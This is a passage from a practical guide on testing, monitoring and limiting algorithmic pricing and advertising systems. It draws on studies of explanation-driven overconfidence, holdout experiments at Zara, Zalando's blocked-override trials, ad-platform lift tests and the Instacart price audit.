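Researchers tested the first part of this argument at six job centres in a European country. An algorithm rated how likely newly registered people were to remain unemployed for a year or more, and counsellors then gave their own ratings. At three randomly chosen centres, the counsellors also saw the six factors that most influenced the algorithm's rating, according to SHAP. Counsellors at all six centres then stated their confidence in the final rating on a scale from 1 to 5.

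The researchers used the counsellors' ratings to work out which factors the counsellors treated as important, such as age and receiving a certain benefit. They then compared cases in which at least four of SHAP's six factors were on this list with cases in which none were. The difference in confidence between the two sets of cases was 0.28 points larger at the centres that displayed the factors. When the comparison included cases with one or two matches, the effect shrank to 0.03 points.

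The experiment measured confidence, not whether the ratings were right, and it covered only six centres. The counsellors had also seen the algorithm's rating before giving theirs, so it is harder to tell what they would have thought on their own. But the analysts at DeepNetwork behaved similarly when they accepted a model because its main factors were familiar. A manager who thinks rain sells boots will probably feel surer of a price if the explanation includes rain, whether or not the price is good. Wan and colleagues suggest teaching staff how the algorithm works and where it fails, and letting them see real outcomes.

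A firm can measure how explanations affect its own managers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a design that reveals information in stages to separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of its explanation. A pricing team could add one step to the test that measures weight on advice. After the manager revises her sales forecast, she would see the explanation and revise again. If the last revision moves her towards the system's forecast as often when that forecast is bad as when it is good, the explanation is only making her more likely to accept it.

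### Who chooses the explanation

When several explanations are correct, whoever supplies them can choose the one that earns them the most. Greene and colleagues simulated a market in which lenders show an advertisement beside each explanation of a credit decision and earn money from clicks. They generated counterfactual explanations for 330 applicants and scaled the results to the 75.5 million credit card applications they estimate Americans make in a year.

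One study assumed that advertisers would pay ten times as much for four topics, including housing and employment, as for others. Under that assumption, a lender that gave priority to explanations on those topics would have raised its advertising revenue by 110 percent, from $4.5 million to $9.4 million, while still giving applicants technically correct explanations. Adding a factor that was unnecessary to the explanations but valuable to advertisers would have raised revenue by 151 percent.

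The market is hypothetical, and the size of the gain depends on the assumed prices, but companies that sell advertising or pricing software have the same incentive. Suppose an advertising campaign missed its target, but would have met it with a 20 percent larger budget or if it had left out two websites that performed poorly. Both explanations are true, but the platform earns more if the client hears only the one about the budget.

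Pricing vendors may have a similar interest, since they may gain from higher prices if they take a share of revenue or if profitable clients stay longer. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) reports that companies selling repricing software often warn their clients against price wars, and that some have built language-model assistants into their products. When such an assistant explains why a price should not fall, its advice may serve the vendor's interest.

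An executive can limit the supplier's choice of explanations by setting the rule for choosing them in advance. She might ask for every change that would have met the target on its own, ordered by cost to her firm. The supplier should also have to name the explanation method before seeing the results, because different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same output. Greene and colleagues cite research in which data scientists faced with conflicting explanations often picked their favourite.

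Cheng and colleagues note that small changes in the data can alter the factors a method reports, so an explanation can change even when nobody is selecting it. An analyst can test for this by changing a detail that should not matter, such as adding one cent to a product's list price, and rerunning the explanation. If the algorithm's price hardly changes but the main reason does, that reason is too unstable to act on.

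### Predict first, then run the system

The most direct test of an explanation is whether someone who has only the explanation can predict what the system will do. An executive can ask for someone to use it to predict the system's output on new cases, then run those cases to check the predictions.

Suppose the director gets the toaster's Shapley values and uses them to predict the price if the rival reverses its rise. She subtracts €2.50 from €26 and gets €23.50, but the system charges €22. The values were calculated correctly, but they don't show how much the price would fall if only the rival's rise were reversed. Checking her prediction lets her discover this before she relies on the values in a meeting. A list of the four prices would have been more useful to her.

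A fuller version takes a few days:

1. The development team sets aside a copy of the system that nobody changes during the test. If the system learns by trying out prices, the team switches that off in the copy.
2. Someone outside the team picks 200 cases, 100 at random and 100 with unusual inputs or combinations, such as low stock together with a rival's rise.
3. Two managers who have the explanation and the inputs, but not the prices, write down what they expect the system to charge.
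4. The team runs the cases, and someone from finance compares the results.

The managers' score needs a benchmark, such as the score from guessing that every price will be the same as last week. If most prices rarely change, that guess might come within 50 cents on 88 of the 100 random cases. If the managers do so on 90, the explanation may have added nothing, because a score of 90 on 100 cases is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 83 to 94 percent. The unusual cases are more informative. If the managers get only 40 of those right, the explanation fails where they are most likely to need it.

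The test should also cover factors the explanation leaves out. If the explanation lists only stock and rivals' prices, changing the customer's postcode or type of phone should not change the price. If it does, the explanation has omitted something that could matter to customers and regulators. A language-model agent can give different answers to the same question, so the team should run each case several times when testing one.

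A good score applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Greene and colleagues describe a rejected applicant who follows the recommendation in an explanation and goes to business school, then finds that the employer has updated its model. The firm should repeat the test with new cases after every major update.

If a vendor refuses to run test cases, the firm can check the explanation against the system's prices over the coming weeks. Each Monday, a manager uses the new stock figures and rivals' prices to write down what the explanation implies for the prices of 50 products before opening the system's price list.

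## Testing the system from outside

An explanation can be accurate even when the price is bad, as with the €26 toaster. To learn whether a system raises profit, a firm has to compare what it earns with and without it.

The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly suggested in 2016 that people can trust an algorithm with hidden rules if it meets four conditions: its creators have said what outcome they want and outsiders can verify it, success is measurable, the creators' goals match the users', and the algorithm leads to better decisions in the long term. An aircraft autopilot easily meets the second condition because instruments show whether the plane is on course. No instrument shows whether a price is right. If profit rises in the month after a shoe shop installs pricing software, the software may be the cause, or an early frost may have increased demand.

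Keeping the software out of some stores lets the firm separate the software's effect on profit from the frost's. The frost affects stores with and without the software alike, so if the firm chose these holdout stores at random, the difference in average profit between the two groups is an estimate of the software's incremental effect.

That estimate is only an average. A gain of €200 per store could mean that nine stores in ten gained €300 and the tenth lost €700. A three-month test will probably miss a fault that occurs once every two years, and it can't show whether the gain came from deceiving customers. The comparison also misses any effect that both groups share equally, such as the benefit to all stores if rivals respond to the software by raising their prices across the whole country.

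### Designing the test

Zara's clearance pilot is a useful model because the researchers who ran it published the design in detail. *Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer* (Caro and Gallien, 2011) describes a test in all Belgian and Irish stores from January to March 2009, during the clearance sale for the 2008 autumn and winter season.

A firm should choose which outcome to measure, and over what period, before it sees any results. Zara's managers watched several figures, including the share of stock sold. The researchers chose to measure income from the whole clearance period, including what wholesalers paid for the leftovers, as a share of the stock's full-price value. In Ireland, the product groups that the software priced ended with 80 percent of their stock sold, compared with 90 percent for the same groups in Belgium, where managers set the prices. The researchers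 estimate that the software raised income in Ireland, but anyone who judged it by the share of stock sold would have called it a failure there.

The firm next decides whether to randomly assign stores, products or regions to the system. The system must be able to price these units separately, so the firm cannot test software store by store if it sets one price for a whole country.

Spillovers limit the choice further. Two similar boots might each sell 100 pairs a week. If the software prices only one of them and makes it cheaper, that boot might sell 130 pairs and the other 80, because 20 customers switched. The test would show an advantage of 50 pairs, but the shop would have sold only 10 more. To avoid this, a firm can keep products that compete for the same customers in the same group, and neighbouring stores too. Shared targets cause a similar problem. At Zalando, where a revenue target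 covers a whole country, a new optimiser that priced half the products would change how much revenue the other half had to earn.

Zara's managers expected shoppers to switch between similar women's clothes. They thought switching was unlikely between 12 product groups of classic designs, for women in their late twenties and older, and 8 groups of more fashionable items for younger women. The researchers therefore kept each set whole and swapped the treatment between the two countries:

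| | Belgium | Ireland | Rest of Western Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 classic groups | Software | Managers | Managers |
| 8 fashionable groups | Managers | Software | Managers |
| Income from classic groups minus fashionable groups, in percentage points | 0.5 | −4.8 | −2.2 |

Where managers priced everything, the classic groups did 2.2 points worse than the fashionable ones. In Belgium, where the software priced the classic groups, they did 0.5 points better, an improvement of 2.7 points. In Ireland, the software priced the fashionable groups, and their lead grew by 2.6 points. Comparing two sets of clothes within the same country removes the effect of anything that helped or hurt the whole sale there, and comparing with the rest of Western Europe removes the usual difference between the sets.

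### How far to trust the Zara result

Caro and Gallien repeated the calculation for 2006 and 2007, when managers had set all the prices and the software's apparent effect should have been close to zero. In Ireland in 2007 it was 2.3 points, nearly as large as in the pilot, so the Irish result is weak evidence on its own. In Belgium that year it was −1.7 points. The swap between countries makes the overall pilot result convincing, because the apparent effect averaged over both countries is about 2.65 points in the pilot and no more than 0.3 points in either earlier year.

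The best-known figure from the pilot, a 5.8 percent rise in clearance revenue, is slightly high. It represents a gain of 2.9 percentage points on clearance income that is usually about 50 percent of full-price value. That calculation leaves out one Irish product group in which managers repeatedly rejected the software's prices. With the group included, the rise is about 5.3 percent. Excluding it makes sense for judging the prices themselves, but managers at a firm that buys the software will sometimes reject its prices too.

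The researchers do not mention a random draw. Zara gave them the two countries, and they assigned the product groups themselves. Their significance tests also count each store as a separate observation, although all the stores in a country had the same prices and weather. A mild winter in Ireland could reduce knitwear sales in every store there, and adding more Irish stores would not average out that effect. The tests therefore overstate how certain the result is.

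Managers in Zara's pilot drew up their own price lists without seeing the software's, and the pricing committee and country managers then decided which to use. The pilot therefore measured the effect of recommendations that people could reject. It did not measure how much rejecting them helped or hurt, which Zalando measured by blocking some overrides at random.

At first, people in the pricing meetings focused mostly on the software's forecasts, which missed weekly sales by about 24 percent on average in both countries. Caro and Gallien say it took a concerted effort to turn the discussion to revenue. A firm that judged the software by its forecasts might have dropped a system that was making money.

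### How many stores a test needs

A well-designed test can still be too small. Suppose a retailer's weekly profit per store has a standard deviation of €2,000, meaning roughly two-thirds of stores are within €2,000 of the average, and a vendor promises a gain of €200 per store per week. With ten stores in each group, ordinary differences between stores would hide a gain of that size.

By the usual standard, the test should wrongly find an effect only 5 percent of the time if the software does nothing, and should detect the effect 80 percent of the time if the software adds €200. Statisticians call the second figure the test's power.

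The difference between two group averages has a standard error, its typical chance variation, equal to the standard deviation times the square root of 2/n, where n is the number of stores in each group. To meet the 5 percent standard, the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. To clear that bar 80 percent of the time, the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.8 in total. Solving for n gives:

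stores in each group = 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation ÷ gain)²

For this retailer, that is 2 × (2.8 × 2,000 ÷ 200)², or 1,568 stores in each group. Few retailers have 3,136 stores.

Earlier data can make the test much smaller. Most of the variation in profit comes from lasting differences between stores, such as a flagship that always earns more than a kiosk. The analyst can remove the predictable part by comparing each store's profit with what its own history predicts. If past profit explains three-quarters of the variation between stores, the standard deviation halves to €1,000 and the test needs 392 stores in each group, a quarter of the original number.

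A retailer with 200 stores, 100 in each group, can use the same formula to find the smallest gain it could reliably detect. With a standard deviation of €1,000, that is about €400, so the test could not reliably detect a gain of €200. To detect smaller gains, the retailer could run the test for longer, since average profit over several weeks varies less than one week's profit. Four weeks would halve the standard deviation again if a store's weekly profits were independent of each other, but they usually aren't entirely.

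Gains from pricing software are normally small. Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, advertises that its software raises a grocer's sales by 1 to 3 percent. A store manager would not notice a change that small, and a short pilot in a dozen stores would not detect it.

### Stopping and deciding

The firm should fix the test's end date in advance. If the software has no effect, but an analyst checks the results every week for ten weeks and stops at the first significant difference, the chance of a false success rises from 5 percent to about 19 percent. Knowledge at Wharton's *What Marketers Are Doing Wrong in Data Analytics* describes a study of p-hacking in A/B tests, which compare two versions of something such as a web page. P-hacking means making choices during a test or analysis that can turn a chance difference into an apparent discovery. The article reports that 57 percent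 of marketers analysed their data incorrectly.

A statistically significant gain may still be too small to justify buying the software. In the test with 392 stores in each group, the standard error is about €71, so if the measured gain is €150 a week, the plausible range is roughly €10 to €290. The software probably helps, but if the vendor charges €100 per store, the firm may still lose money on it. To detect a gain of €100 above the fee, the firm would again need 1,568 stores in each group, even with the earlier data.

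An executive can avoid much of the later argument by writing down the decision rule before the test. For example, the firm could buy if the whole range is above the fee, decline if the whole range is below it, and otherwise extend the test once by a fixed number of weeks. A test that finds nothing significant does not show that the software is useless, because with 80 percent power, one test in five misses a real gain of the promised size.

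### What an advertising dashboard counts

Outside tests are even more necessary for automated advertising, because the platform both sells the ads and reports how well they worked. Google's Performance Max is a single campaign that runs across the company's services, including Search and YouTube. According to Search Engine Land, its predecessor, Smart Shopping, took away reports on search terms, placements and channels. It also took away negative keywords, the words for which an advertiser does not want its ad to appear.

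Google has since restored much of this. In *New Performance Max steering and reporting updates coming in 2026*, Google says it added negative keywords for individual campaigns and reports on channels and search terms last year, and promises more ways to steer campaigns and see where the budget goes. Advertisers can also target by device and age, and suggest up to 50 search themes for each group of ads, according to Google's *Unlock more visibility and control in Performance Max*.

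These controls have gaps. Google's *About the search terms report in Performance Max* explains that negative keywords apply only to Search and Shopping, so an advertiser who wants to keep a term out of display and video advertising has to exclude it separately. The placement report described in Google's *Campaign level performance* counts how often advertisements appeared in each place, but a high count does not mean they sold anything.

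On Meta, an advertiser sets the goal, target audience, budget, bids and advertisements. Each time someone could see an advertisement, an auction weighs the bids against predictions of how that person will respond (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025, *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*). Meta's automated tools, called Advantage+, take over more of the choices, such as audience and placement.

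Better reports still do not show which sales the advertising caused. In a hypothetical campaign costing €50,000, the platform shows the advertisement to 100,000 people, and 1,000 of them buy. It withholds the advertisement from another 100,000 people, chosen at random from those who would otherwise have seen it, and 800 of them buy anyway.

| | Sales | Cost per sale |
|---|---|---|
| Credited by the platform | 1,000 | €50 |
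| Incremental effect | 200 | €250 |

If each sale brings in €100 before advertising costs, the credited figures show a profit of €50,000, but the campaign actually brought in an extra €20,000 and lost €30,000. Allowing for chance, the campaign plausibly produced between about 117 and 283 extra sales, so each one cost between €177 and €427. Even the lower figure is more than three times the cost per sale shown on the dashboard.

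The control group has to be made up of people the platform would have shown the advertisement to. Platforms look for likely buyers, so people who see an advertisement would buy more than other people even if it had no effect. Meta's Lift tests therefore run the normal auction for everyone. If the tested advertisement wins for someone in the control group, the software removes it just before display and shows the next best one. The test then counts all sales in both groups, whether or not the platform can link them to an advertisement.

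A firm that does not want to rely on the platform's measurement can switch the campaign off in randomly chosen regions and compare total sales, including those in physical shops, using its own accounts. Regions differ much more than large random groups of people do, so the test needs many regions or a long run. The sample-size formula applies with regions in place of stores.

### A/B tests with different audiences

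Platforms also let advertisers compare two advertisements in A/B tests, but the results are easy to misread. *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) shows this with the example of a landscaper who tests one advertisement that shows attractive gardens and another that stresses saving water. The platform randomly decides which advertisement each person is eligible to see, but then shows each one to the eligible people it predicts are most likely to respond. Nature lovers may mostly see the advertisement about water, while people interested in home decoration may mostly see the one about beauty.

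This can make the worse advertisement win. In the following made-up figures, advertisement A gets a better response from both keen gardeners and everyone else:

| | Response of gardeners | Response of others | Gardeners' share of audience | Overall response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement A | 6% | 2% | 20% | 2.8% |
| Advertisement B | 5% | 1% | 80% | 4.2% |

B wins because the platform showed it mainly to gardeners. If the landscaper used B's message on posters, which everyone sees, she would be choosing the weaker message.

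Braun and Schwartz encountered the problem while helping the City of Detroit recruit staff through Facebook and Instagram. They tested 14 advertisements on people aged 18 to 40 living near the city. Women made up 52.2 percent of those who saw the advertisements for domestic violence officers, but 47.4 percent of those who saw the ones for patrol officers. The difference is small, but gender is one of the few characteristics the platform reports. The audiences may have differed more in interests and habits, which the researchers could not see.

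Burtch and colleagues measured the problem on a much larger scale, using Meta's own data. In 181,890 A/B tests, 22 percent of the comparisons of audience characteristics showed a difference large enough to matter by a common standard. In 3,204 Lift tests, only 0.16 percent did. Three of the five researchers are Meta employees who own its shares, a fourth works there part-time, and Meta has an interest in the finding that its Lift tests are sound. But the researchers also document the imbalance in Meta's A/B tests, and the Lift result is what one would expect from the auction design.

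Burtch and colleagues regard the audience imbalance in Meta's A/B tests as useful, because an advertiser who will keep using Meta wants to know how each advertisement does with the audience Meta would choose for it. That is reasonable for choosing between two Meta campaigns, but it doesn't help someone choosing a slogan for posters or packaging. The researchers found no imbalance in tests where both advertisements had identical settings and the advertiser chose the placement. However, only three of the 181,890 tests met all their conditions, and a search over two years found another 17.

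Adding a holdout to each advertisement shows what that advertisement achieved with its own audience. Braun and Schwartz point out that this does not solve the problem, because the two audiences still differ.

### How outsiders tested Instacart

Customers can also test a pricing system from outside. *Same Cart Different Price*, published in December 2025 by Groundwork Collaborative with Consumer Reports and the media organisation More Perfect Union, examined whether Instacart showed different people different prices for the same groceries. Instacart had bought Eversight, whose software runs price experiments, in 2022.

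In September 2025, 437 volunteers took part in five tests, each covering one Safeway or Target store. In each test, volunteers opened Instacart at the same time, selected the same store and put the same 18 to 20 items in their carts. They sent in screenshots and did not buy anything. The researchers could use 193 of the submissions.

About 74 percent of the items had more than one price, and some had five. A dozen eggs at a Safeway in Washington cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. For items with more than one price, the highest was on average 13 percent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 percent. The price of a whole basket varied by about 7 percent. Some shoppers also saw the same sale price beside different "original" prices, which made the discount look bigger to some than to others.

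In one test, the volunteers were all in the same conference room. The 14 with usable results got different prices, as the online groups did, so the variation did not depend on their location. The researchers also found no meaningful link between prices and age, income, gender or race. This fits Instacart's statement that it assigned customers to prices at random, but a weak link could easily go undetected in a sample of 193 people spread over five stores.

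Groundwork Collaborative estimates that the differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. This estimate is 7 percent of Instacart's figure for a family's annual grocery spending, so it effectively compares a family that always gets an expensive basket with one that always gets a cheap one. If families were assigned prices at random and reassigned between tests, most would get some of each, and much of the difference would cancel out.

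Instacart said that only 10 retailers ran such tests and that most customers saw the standard price. Gardner and Gedye (2026) contrast this with the finding that 92 percent of shoppers paid more than the lowest price, in their February slides, *Same Cart Different Price*. But that figure comes from one Safeway in Seattle. At a Target in Ohio, nearly 63 percent saw one of the two lowest totals, which were 38 cents apart. Instacart's claim and the 92 percent figure could also both be true, because the standard price may be one of the higher ones.

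The outside test revealed more about who set the prices. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a markup to cover its costs, and had been running tests on Target's customers to decide how large that markup should be.

On 22 December 2025, Instacart ended all tests that showed different prices for the same item at the same store. It conceded that the tests had "missed the mark for some customers" and repeated that they had never used personal data. Fortune (2025) reported that Instacart also told customers it was "not okay" that the tests had left some people questioning its prices.

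Instacart's tests resembled the experiments recommended here. Randomising individual customers is statistically efficient because there are so many of them, but two neighbours can then compare screenshots and find different prices. Randomising stores, or changing the price for everyone in alternate weeks, avoids this but requires a larger or longer test. An executive can copy the volunteers' method to check whether her own system shows people different prices. If 5 percent of customers see a different price, 20 randomly chosen shoppers have a 64 percent chance of including at least one of them, and 60 have a 95 percent chance.

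### Watching the system after launch

A successful pilot shows that the system worked under the pilot's conditions. As customers' habits, rivals' prices and the system's own data change afterwards, its performance can decline without any visible fault, a problem engineers call drift.

Forecast errors are usually the earliest sign of a problem, because the firm can check them every week. In the Zara pilot, the forecasts for Ireland missed by 20 percent in the first week, 32 percent in the second-to-last and 42 percent in the last. Caro and Gallien suspect that the stock records had become inaccurate as the shops sold out. A firm could investigate whenever the average error stays outside its usual range for two weeks in a row. It should also check whether most of the errors are in the same direction. Errors in both directions may only reflect chance, but if most forecasts are too high, demand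 has probably fallen in a way the system has not picked up.

Unusual outputs need a separate check, since a faulty data feed can ruin a few hundred prices without moving the average. Warning signs include a jump in the number of prices that hit a guardrail, and large price changes for products whose stock, costs and competitors' prices have stayed the same. The firm has to limit the number of alarms, because a rule that flags 1 percent of 50,000 prices produces 500 alarms a week, which nobody will read properly. Staff can check the 50 with the most profit at stake, plus a random sample of all prices to catch faults the rules miss. If 1 percent of all prices are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one.

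Neither check shows whether the system still earns more than the alternative. To measure this, the firm can keep a small holdout after launch. A retailer with 1,000 stores might leave 50 of them on the old pricing method. If the system adds €200 per store per week, this costs €10,000 a week in lost profit. If weekly profit per store has a standard deviation of €1,000, a quarter of data lets the firm estimate the weekly gain per store to within about €80. The estimate is somewhat less precise if a store's good and bad weeks cluster together.

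The firm should periodically draw new holdout stores at random so that the same towns do not always go without the system. It should ignore results from the first weeks after each change, while customers and stock adjust. Advertisers should also repeat their holdouts, because the platform can change its software without telling them. If the gain disappears, the firm can return to its old method, which its staff still know how to run because they have kept using it in the holdout.

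## Setting limits and deciding who may override

Monitoring helps only if someone has the authority to act on the results. A firm must decide how far the system may move a price on its own, who may override that price, and who may switch the system off.

### Three ways to divide the decision

Under full automation, the system's price takes effect and staff can only change its settings. Automation with override lets a person replace the price, as category managers do in Zalando's weekly run. Under recommendation with approval, nothing changes until somebody accepts the new price. The main difference is what happens if nobody acts:

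| | If nobody acts | A bad price | A good price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | New price applies | Stays until someone changes the settings | Applies at once |
| Automation with override | New price applies | Stays until a manager notices | Applies unless a manager rejects it |
| Recommendation with approval | Old price stays | Waits, so a manager can stop it | Also waits |

Waiting for approval can be expensive, even though requiring it looks like the safest choice. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2022) studied nine hotels that receive price recommendations from an outside company. For a given room and arrival date, managers changed the price about once a month, while the recommendation changed four times as often. Accepting a recommendation takes one click, but a manager who wants a different price has to open other screens and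 type it in.

The researchers argue that this effort distorts the recommendations. The outside company wants its clients' revenue to rise because it advertises the results, but it does none of the work of changing prices. Managers tend to ignore small changes and act on large ones, so the company gains if its software exaggerates. The estimated exaggeration is about 20 percent of the price change. If the best price for a room rises from €100 to €110, the software recommends €112. A manager who accepts overshoots by €2, but is still closer to the best price than if she had kept the price at €100.

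Garcia and colleagues estimate that full automation would cut the hotels' losses from wrong prices by 8 to 35 percent. About 80 percent of that reduction would come from changing prices more often, and 10 percent from removing the exaggeration. These figures come from a model of how managers behave, not from an experiment. The researchers also inferred the exaggeration from prices rather than from the software's code. Still, an executive whose managers ignore most recommendations should check how much work it takes to accept or change one.

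Some pricing companies offer a compromise in which the system makes changes within an agreed range by itself and a person approves any change outside it. The firm then has to choose the range.

### The $23 million textbook and the one-penny stock

The biologist Michael Eisen recounts in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that in spring 2011 his laboratory wanted another copy of the textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of two new ones cost $1.7 million. Eisen watched both prices rise from day to day until 18 April. The next day the cheaper copy fell to $106.23 and the other followed to $134.97, evidently because somebody had noticed.

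A limit on weekly changes would have slowed this spiral without stopping it. Starting from $134.97 and rising by 10 percent a week, the price would still have passed $19,000 after a year. A fixed maximum would have worked much better, even if only one seller had set it. If the cheaper seller had capped its price at $150, the other seller's price, which was set at about 1.27 times its rival's, would have stopped at about $191. The maximum has to be set independently of recent prices, for example from the list price or the cost of a used copy.

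The textbook's price probably lost the sellers little more than a sale or two. Prices that are too low are more dangerous because customers buy at them. RepricerExpress is a program that automatically adjusts independent sellers' prices to keep them competitive. Between 7 and 8 pm on Friday 12 December 2014, a fault in the program cut some prices on Amazon's British site to one penny. Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) quotes a video games retailer who had already shipped goods worth £10,990.78.

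Accounts of the largest losses differ. *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell for a penny on Amazon* (Smith, 2014) reports losses of up to $30,000, while Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite a newspaper report of up to £100,000. Amazon said it had cancelled the vast majority of the affected orders, according to the trade site EcommerceBytes.

A minimum price equal to each item's cost would have prevented these sales, provided it still worked when the repricing program failed. A limit stored inside the program may fail with it, so the seller's own shop system could instead reject any price below cost, whichever program sent it. A second rule could hold all price changes if more than, say, 1 percent of prices fall by over half within an hour. This would catch the fault even for products with no recorded cost. EcommerceBytes also quotes advice that sellers ship their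 own orders, which gives them time to check a price before the goods leave.

### What a limit costs

Guardrails also block good prices. The shop in the earlier pricing example pays €5 for a product, sells 100 minus 4 times the price each week, and makes the most profit at €15. If the product becomes fashionable and weekly sales rise to 140 minus 4 times the price, the best price is €20. A shop that limits changes to 10 percent a week charges €16.50, then €18.15, then €19.97. Over those three weeks, it makes about €63 less profit than the €2,700 it could have made at €20.

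The same limit saves much more when a data feed fails. If a faulty feed causes the system to set a price of €1 for a week, the shop loses €384 without the limit. With it, the price falls only to €13.50 and the shop earns €391, a difference of €775. In this example, the limit pays for itself if at least one such fault occurs for every 12 such jumps in demand.

In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, Chen, Hu and Li (2022) analyse mathematically when a limit helps. In their example, software recommends $5.10 for a gallon of petrol, a station around the corner charges $4.80, and the manager refuses to go above $5.00. They show that if the software's prices approach the best price as data accumulate, a cap based on the manager's fixed experience usually adds nothing. A cap can help if the software ignores competitors, assumes the wrong relationship between price and demand,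 or uses data that contain errors. An executive who cannot inspect the system can rarely rule out these problems, so she has good reason to keep some limits even on a system that has performed well.

Limits need regular review. If a limit holds back hundreds of prices a week, and staff check a sample of them and find nothing wrong, the limit is probably too tight.

### What happened when Zalando blocked overrides

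Guardrails stop extreme prices, but most overrides replace ordinary prices. In two field experiments, Huelden and colleagues blocked some of these overrides at random to measure their value.

To limit the risk to the business, the researchers included only overrides that looked poor in advance in the first experiment. They used the system's forecasts to compare profit margins at the manager's price and the system's price, ranked all overrides by the difference, and kept the worse half. This left 32,897 products in 12 countries. They grouped products that shoppers might substitute for each other, then randomly chose half the groups. For 15 days, any discount a category manager proposed for a product in those groups had no effect. The managers did not know about the experiment.

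The second experiment lasted 13 days and covered 650,000 products in eight countries. This time the researchers blocked every override in the chosen groups, whatever its predicted quality. Managers had proposed overrides, and pricing managers had approved them, for about 7 percent of the product and country combinations. On those items, blocking had the following effects:

| Effect of blocking | First experiment: overrides predicted to be poor | Second experiment: all overrides | Second experiment: worse half | Second experiment: better half |
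|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% | +14% | +14% |
| Sales | −65% | −39% | −27% | −50% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% | −21% | −51% |
| Profit | +237% | −13% (not significant) | +11% (not significant) | −32% |

Prices rose in every column because Zalando's managers can only lower a price, so blocking them leaves it higher.

The 237 percent figure is the gain divided by the size of the profit or loss that the items would have made with the overrides. It could therefore mean that a profit of €100 became €337, or that a loss of €100 became a profit of €137. Half of these items would have made a profit with the overrides and half a loss. A gain also looks large as a percentage when the starting amount is close to zero.

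The second experiment's worse half contained the same kind of override as the first experiment, but blocking those overrides raised profit by only about 11 percent, which could be chance. The researchers attribute the lack of significance to the smaller sample, but that does not explain why the estimate was so much lower. The two experiments covered different weeks and countries, which may account for some of the difference. Executives should take the direction of the first result seriously but not expect a gain of that size.

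Blocking the better half of the overrides reduced profit by about a third, with a plausible range from 11 to 54 percent, so the managers evidently had information that was missing from the system. The plausible effect of blocking all overrides ranges from a 29 percent fall in profit to a 4 percent rise. Zalando therefore could not have counted on a gain from abolishing overrides, but it could have gained by separating the better ones from the worse.

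Huelden and colleagues offer two explanations for the mixture. Managers follow fashion trends that no database records, but they also propose the same discount for every country, and prices varied more between countries once the experiment blocked their overrides. The researchers also suspect, but did not test, that some good overrides went beyond the system's guardrails. A limit may have kept the system from making a large discount that its forecasts supported, and a manager with independent knowledge then made the cut.

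Three of the four researchers worked at Zalando, which had an interest in showing that its forecasts can identify bad overrides. But a company that only wanted to promote its algorithm would probably not have published the finding that managers' better overrides raised profit.

### What two weeks leave out

A short experiment measures the profit on goods sold but can miss what happens to unsold stock. A shop might have 100 pairs of boots that cost it €45 each. With the manager's discount, it charges €50, sells all of them in two weeks and makes a profit of €500. If the firm blocks the discount, the shop charges €65, sells 35 pairs and makes €700. Blocking the discount appears to have gained €200, but that figure leaves out the 65 unsold pairs.

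But the shop still has 65 pairs. If it later clears them at €35, it loses €650 on them and ends up with a profit of only €50. Blocking was the better choice only if the remaining boots sell for more than about €42 a pair. Huelden and colleagues report profit only during the experiments, so their results leave out what the leftover stock later sold for. That omission matters particularly at Zalando, where managers told the researchers that they often propose discounts to correct overstocking. The benefit of blocking may therefore be smaller than the first experiment suggests.

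People also need time to change their behaviour. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* (2024) describes a pharmacy chain that gave local managers the authority to set prices. The managers began using it only after two months, so a two-week test would have found no effect. They then tended to raise the prices of drugs that were already expensive. Laboratory experiments by the same researchers suggest that practice and immediate feedback could reduce this habit.

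### Where people know more than the system

Other firms' results help predict which overrides are worth keeping. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports on a retailer of replacement car parts whose merchants could override a data-driven tool's decisions about which parts to stock, not what to charge. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall but increased it for products in their growth stage.

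That pattern makes sense because a tool that learns from past sales has little data on new products. A part for a car model launched last year has a short sales history, but a merchant may know how many of those cars are on the road. For a part that has sold steadily for a decade, the tool's data probably includes everything that matters.

In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer studied an American metals company whose salespeople set a price for each customer's order. They built a model of each salesperson rather than calculating the most profitable price. Each model learned from the salesperson's past quotes how she adjusted her margin to things like the cost of the metal, the size of the order and the customer. It did not learn which quotes customers had accepted.

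A model that copies a salesperson's own judgement can help her because people are inconsistent. After losing a sale in the morning, for example, she might price differently in the afternoon for no good reason. The model applies her usual policy every time, so it also repeats any mistake she makes consistently.

For eight working days, the company randomly chose which of more than 2,000 quotes would come with the model's recommendation. Salespeople could accept it, adjust it or keep their own price. Profit per product line was $10.95, or 11 percent, higher on quotes with a recommendation.

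The researchers then simulated other arrangements, using an estimate of how customers respond to prices. Letting the models price everything raised expected profit by 4.9 percent over the salespeople's own prices. A hybrid raised it by 7.8 percent. In the hybrid, another program predicted whether the salesperson or her model would earn more on each quote, and it sent more of the complex orders to the salesperson. Both figures are predictions, so they aren't comparable with the 11 percent from the experiment. But the hybrid is a useful alternative to letting people choose when to override, because the firm decides in advance which cases need a person.

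### Whether a right to override wins acceptance

Firms often let staff override a system in the hope that this will make them more willing to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tested this with 288 people who predicted students' scores on a mathematics test. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32 percent chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 76 percent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

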